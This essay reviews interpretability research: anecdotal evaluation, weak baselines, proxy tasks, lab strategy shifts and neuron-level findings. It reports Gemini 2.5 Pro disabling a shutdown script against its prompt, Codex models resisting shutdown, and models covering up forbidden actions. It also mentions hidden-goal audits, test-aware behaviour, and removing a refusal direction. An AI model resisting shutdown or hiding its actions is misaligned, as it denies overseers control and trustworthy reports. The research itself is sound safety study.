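A striking example shows that a method can work, but not how often. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (Zhou, Huang and Li, 2026) measured reliance on such examples in research that applies interpretability methods to machine-learning models of genetic data. A language model extracted the methods and results from 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025. One of the researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the extracted answers.

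In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single interpretability method. Nearly half judged the output by eye, and under 3% confirmed it with a laboratory experiment. Most reported one to three successes, typically without saying how many other cases they had examined.

Zhou and colleagues then ran five methods on three models that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. Each method scores every position in a DNA sequence by its importance to the prediction. The researchers took the highest-scoring stretch and measured how much of it overlapped with the true binding site, known from a database. On one of the models, the median overlap was above 50% for a protein with a long, distinctive binding pattern. For two other proteins, SP1 and TBP, nearly every overlap was close to zero.

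Even so, a researcher could easily have published attractive pictures. The data contained 1,808 SP1 sequences with known binding sites, so a method that worked on only 5% of them would supply about 90 good examples, far more than the three needed for a paper.

The methods also disagreed with each other. For the two that agreed best, the Jaccard index of their top 20 positions averaged 0.494. That corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as agreement on fewer than half.

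Some of the near-zero overlaps may reflect what the model learned rather than a failure of interpretation. SP1 and TBP bind in stretches of DNA with an unusual overall composition, and a model could have learned to recognise that composition instead of the binding site. A correct explanation of such a model would highlight DNA outside the site. Either way, a biologist who saw only three chosen successes would draw the wrong conclusion.

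Most of the remedies take little extra work. Zhou and colleagues recommend using at least three different methods, comparing them with random scores, choosing the measure before looking at the results, and reporting the whole distribution. The same advice applies to language models. Astral Codex Ten notes that a feature that appears to represent God may also respond to any awe-inspiring text.

### Weak baselines

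A weak baseline can make a new method look like an advance. SAE probes, for example, seemed to win only because the probes they were compared with used a single token. Nanda and colleagues suggest that one reason this keeps happening is a strong bias among interpretability researchers, themselves included, towards intellectually satisfying techniques. A researcher with that bias will tend to put more effort into the new method than into the baseline.

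A test can also lead researchers to think they needn't try the simple method. In an earlier exercise, researchers searched for a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. Nanda and colleagues point out that some of the successful approaches amounted to an elaborate text search, because the researchers' data included some obviously suspicious training documents. Without a plain text search as a baseline, nobody could tell how much the extra complexity contributed.

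For methods that alter a model's training, the baseline is better training data, which Google DeepMind's *How Can Interpretability Researchers Help AGI Go Well?* (2025) calls an extremely strong competitor. Reading or changing activations makes most sense where better data is hard to produce, such as tests that a capable model won't recognise as tests.

### Small models in place of large ones

Researchers often develop a method on a small model, where experiments take little compute and they can inspect every part. One of the first celebrated SAE results came from an artificially simple model with 512 neurons. According to Astral Codex Ten, strategies that worked on such models then failed on real language models.

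Most circuit methods explain a single pass through the network, which produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, choosing each partly at random, and an early "wait" can change the rest of the text. An explanation of one pass therefore leaves out most of what led to the answer.

Google DeepMind describes a simpler method for this case. Researchers test whether a sentence in the reasoning matters by rerunning the model 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then comparing how often the model reaches the right answer. They don't need access to activations, although they could use them afterwards to study the important steps.

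### DeepMind's proxy tasks

Nanda and colleagues no longer aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. They want research to contribute, preferably within about ten years, to the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Each project needs a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would bring that outcome closer, and a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the researchers that they had made progress towards the goal.

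One project they supervised aimed to control what a model learns when its training data contains a misleading cue that nobody can remove. In the proxy task, every training example contained such a cue, and the researchers could not change the data. After several failed attempts, they kept the model from learning the cue by removing the directions for unwanted concepts from its activations during training.

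Researchers can also start from curiosity, but Nanda and colleagues advise them to set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task on which the discovery makes a difference. They want evidence about behaviour, so finding that steering with a vector makes a model more likely to commit blackmail counts for more than a plausible label on an SAE feature.

Their other rule is to try the simplest method first. They applied it when Gemini 2.5 Pro, working through a list of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model did this even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied, so they ended the investigation without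 examining the model's activations.

Stopping here was sensible, but the explanation may not hold for other models. Another group, Palisade, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when given the clearer instruction. The method also relies on the model writing down its reasons, which newer models do less reliably.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly worked on a long-term programme to break models into interpretable parts and explain how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that should help with safety now or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic research, including on how training generalises.

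Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what people need from interpretability. Models have attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what those models represented internally at the time. The team also wants to predict how future training will affect a model's behaviour. But Lindsey acknowledges that it has proved difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms.

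The two announcements are not independent evidence that the pragmatic approach is better. DeepMind's main example is the Sonnet 4.5 audit, which Lindsey's team carried out, and Lindsey commented on DeepMind's draft.

The teams also work differently. According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful for confirming a result but not for guiding the research. The Sonnet 4.5 work began because researchers were curious what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues attribute the team's success partly to good judgement and partly to being among the first to study each new Claude model, when there is still a lot to find. Few outside researchers can study the models that early.

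### The case for and against full understanding

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had criticised the field more harshly earlier in 2025, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that a large neural network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that people should not expect to reduce its behaviour to mechanisms simple enough to understand. They recommended starting from large-scale patterns in a model's activations instead of individual parts. Hendrycks also left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 research agenda.

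DeepMind's experience supports the complaint that the work had produced little of practical use. It doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that more time and investment would achieve it.

Four days after DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that two models can behave identically for different reasons, for instance if one is honest and the other is waiting for an opportunity, and that knowing their mechanisms would distinguish them. He also argues that future AI may differ greatly from today's, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. As evidence of progress, he cites circuits that are becoming simpler and more faithful to the model.

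Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, though they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They think such work already attracts too many people because it is enjoyable. They describe full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and would welcome a complicated method that did well on a practical task. One commenter replied that Newton and Darwin could never have said in advance what their work would be good for. The DeepMind team answers that perseverance is easy compared with knowing which ideas deserve it, and that a time limit forces researchers to choose deliberately.

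Much of this disagreement depends on how useful a partial explanation is. If half an explanation gives half the benefit, years of poor results on practical tasks are strong evidence against a research programme. But if an explanation becomes useful only when it is nearly complete, a programme could fail every test before then and still be on track to succeed. Nanda and colleagues have some evidence for gradual benefits, since researchers used a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5 to improve its audit. This is weaker evidence about problems such as ruling out a hidden plan, because the plan could be in the part of the model that researchers don't yet understand.

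### When a proxy replaces the goal

Another objection is that work on measurable tasks will crowd out work on understanding models. The blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) treats these as separate aims with separate measures of success. A method can improve a safety measure without teaching anyone how the model works, and a discovery about the model may not improve any measure. Researchers who use model internals also have to do extra work that their competitors don't. If only measured improvement counts, the projects that beat simple baselines will survive, whatever they reveal about the model.

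The post uses NLAs as its example and says they may fail on both counts. Nobody can trace a sentence of the output to a part of the activation, and the text may describe reasoning that never took place. This is a fair criticism of NLAs as explanations, but it is too strong as a judgment of their usefulness. Agents with an NLA found a planted motive several times as often as agents with other tools, although even they usually failed.

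Nanda and colleagues reply that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, their claim that a single direction controls refusal implied that removing this direction would make a model answer harmful requests, which can be checked. This works for theories that already make predictions, but research that is still years from its first prediction remains at a disadvantage, so the objection has some force.

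A proxy can also stop tracking the goal without anyone noticing. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would score perfectly on a benchmark full of such statements but miss real strategic deception. They advise researchers to regularly look for ways their proxies could fail, test them on different data and replace those that no longer track the goal. They don't say how often to do this, who should do it or what result should lead researchers to drop a proxy.

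Researchers can sometimes check a proxy against real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) compares how models respond to warnings in tests and in production. Models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what a test is for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated their misbehaviour. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production, so the tests were still useful for ranking models.

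No such check is possible when the goal concerns future models. As a partial substitute, researchers can keep a second proxy task that nobody uses to choose between methods. If scores keep rising on the main task but stay flat on the reserved one, the researchers are probably fitting the quirks of the main task.

### Cammarata's neurons

Chris Olah of Anthropic once suggested that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter", according to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026). Then, on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which disputed the claim that neurons mix unrelated concepts and revived hopes of fully understanding neural networks.

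Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an old image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a pointed shape. It also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). He explains other odd combinations by saying that what a neuron responds to can expand during training. One language neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

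He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, sometimes with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Mowshowitz quotes him as finding similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. For GPT-2 XL, which has 307,200 neurons, he estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

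Sampling error in the 70% figure is about four percentage points either way, but the definition of "one main job" matters much more. A person who searches hard enough can often find a phrase that covers a mixed set of examples, so the test is whether the phrase predicts the neuron's response to new ones. Mowshowitz warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90% on the same measure.

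Researchers disagreed sharply about the essay's importance. Some OpenAI employees called it historic. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought the definition of a single meaning was too loose. Several of Cammarata's examples still looked to him like mixtures. He also worries about completeness, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could contribute to a harmful plan when active with others.

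Goodfire followed up in November with more systematic evidence. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), automatic explanations predict how neurons behave, most neurons have only one combination of context and function, and removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raises its loss by only 2.9%.

The last figure needs the same care as the SAE scores, because a 2.9% rise in loss is equivalent to losing about two-thirds of the training compute for a model with a loss of 2.0 that follows the formula used earlier. testingthewaters raises a broader concern about which prompts researchers use. People want interpretability partly to predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, where a neuron that looks simple on ordinary text may not stay simple.

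The finding helps most with repeatability. Neurons are part of the model, so two teams working on the same model study the same neurons, whereas two SAEs trained from different seeds may share fewer than half of their features. The neuron descriptions can still vary because language models help write them. Automation also looks more feasible than it did in 2023. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for each task, with no further training.

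There is less evidence on revalidation. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so some descriptions of those neurons may still be accurate after an update. A new model has new neurons, which need new descriptions.

Cammarata's percentages don't measure practical benefit, since a perfectly understood neuron may still be a poor detector. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, neurons generally matched trained methods at steering but not at detection. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. In another test, they helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it. Neurons may therefore be more useful for investigations, where SAEs have also done best, than for live monitoring.

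### Applying the criteria too early

Anyone who had applied the four deployment criteria to neurons in 2023 would have rejected them, and the 1.7% figure would have seemed a good reason, but better tools later changed the result. Steering vectors are a clearer example of the risk of rejecting a method too early. Simple vectors did far worse than prompting in AxBench, so an organisation with only that test would have dropped them. Yet a vector made from a single pair of texts was the most effective method in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. A prompt would have been a poor substitute there, because telling a model that it isn't being tested may make it suspicious.

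A comparison with a strong baseline can rule out a method for one job, but it shouldn't end all research on it. The comparison is still worth making early. The poor results of SAE probes gave researchers reason to look for other uses, and discovery turned out to be a better one.

Repeatability is also worth testing early, because other researchers waste time building on a result that disappears with a new random seed. Automation and running costs can wait, because language models keep getting better at this work and a method that needs a specialist today may not need one in two years. Revalidation matters only once someone plans to keep using a method as the model changes.

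Nobody has measured how often early rejection would be a mistake, but historical data could provide an estimate. Suppose reviewers list 100 interpretability methods from several years ago, rate each using only the evidence available then, and find that 10 are in use today. If the ratings would have rejected 5 of those 10, the early test has a false-negative rate of 50%. The reviewers would have to include forgotten methods to avoid cherry-picking examples, and they would need to allow for methods that are unused because funding stopped.

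Researchers could use neurons to test more directly whether usefulness grows gradually with understanding. They could describe nearly all the neurons in a model with several planted faults, then give groups of auditors a random 25%, 50% or 90% of the descriptions and the same number of hours. A control group would have only ordinary tools. If auditors find more faults with each increase in descriptions, partial understanding is already useful, and poor early results should count against a method. If only the 90% group beats the control group, ambitious researchers have good reason to ask for more time. If no group does, describing neurons probably isn't enough for this kind of audit, however complete the descriptions are.
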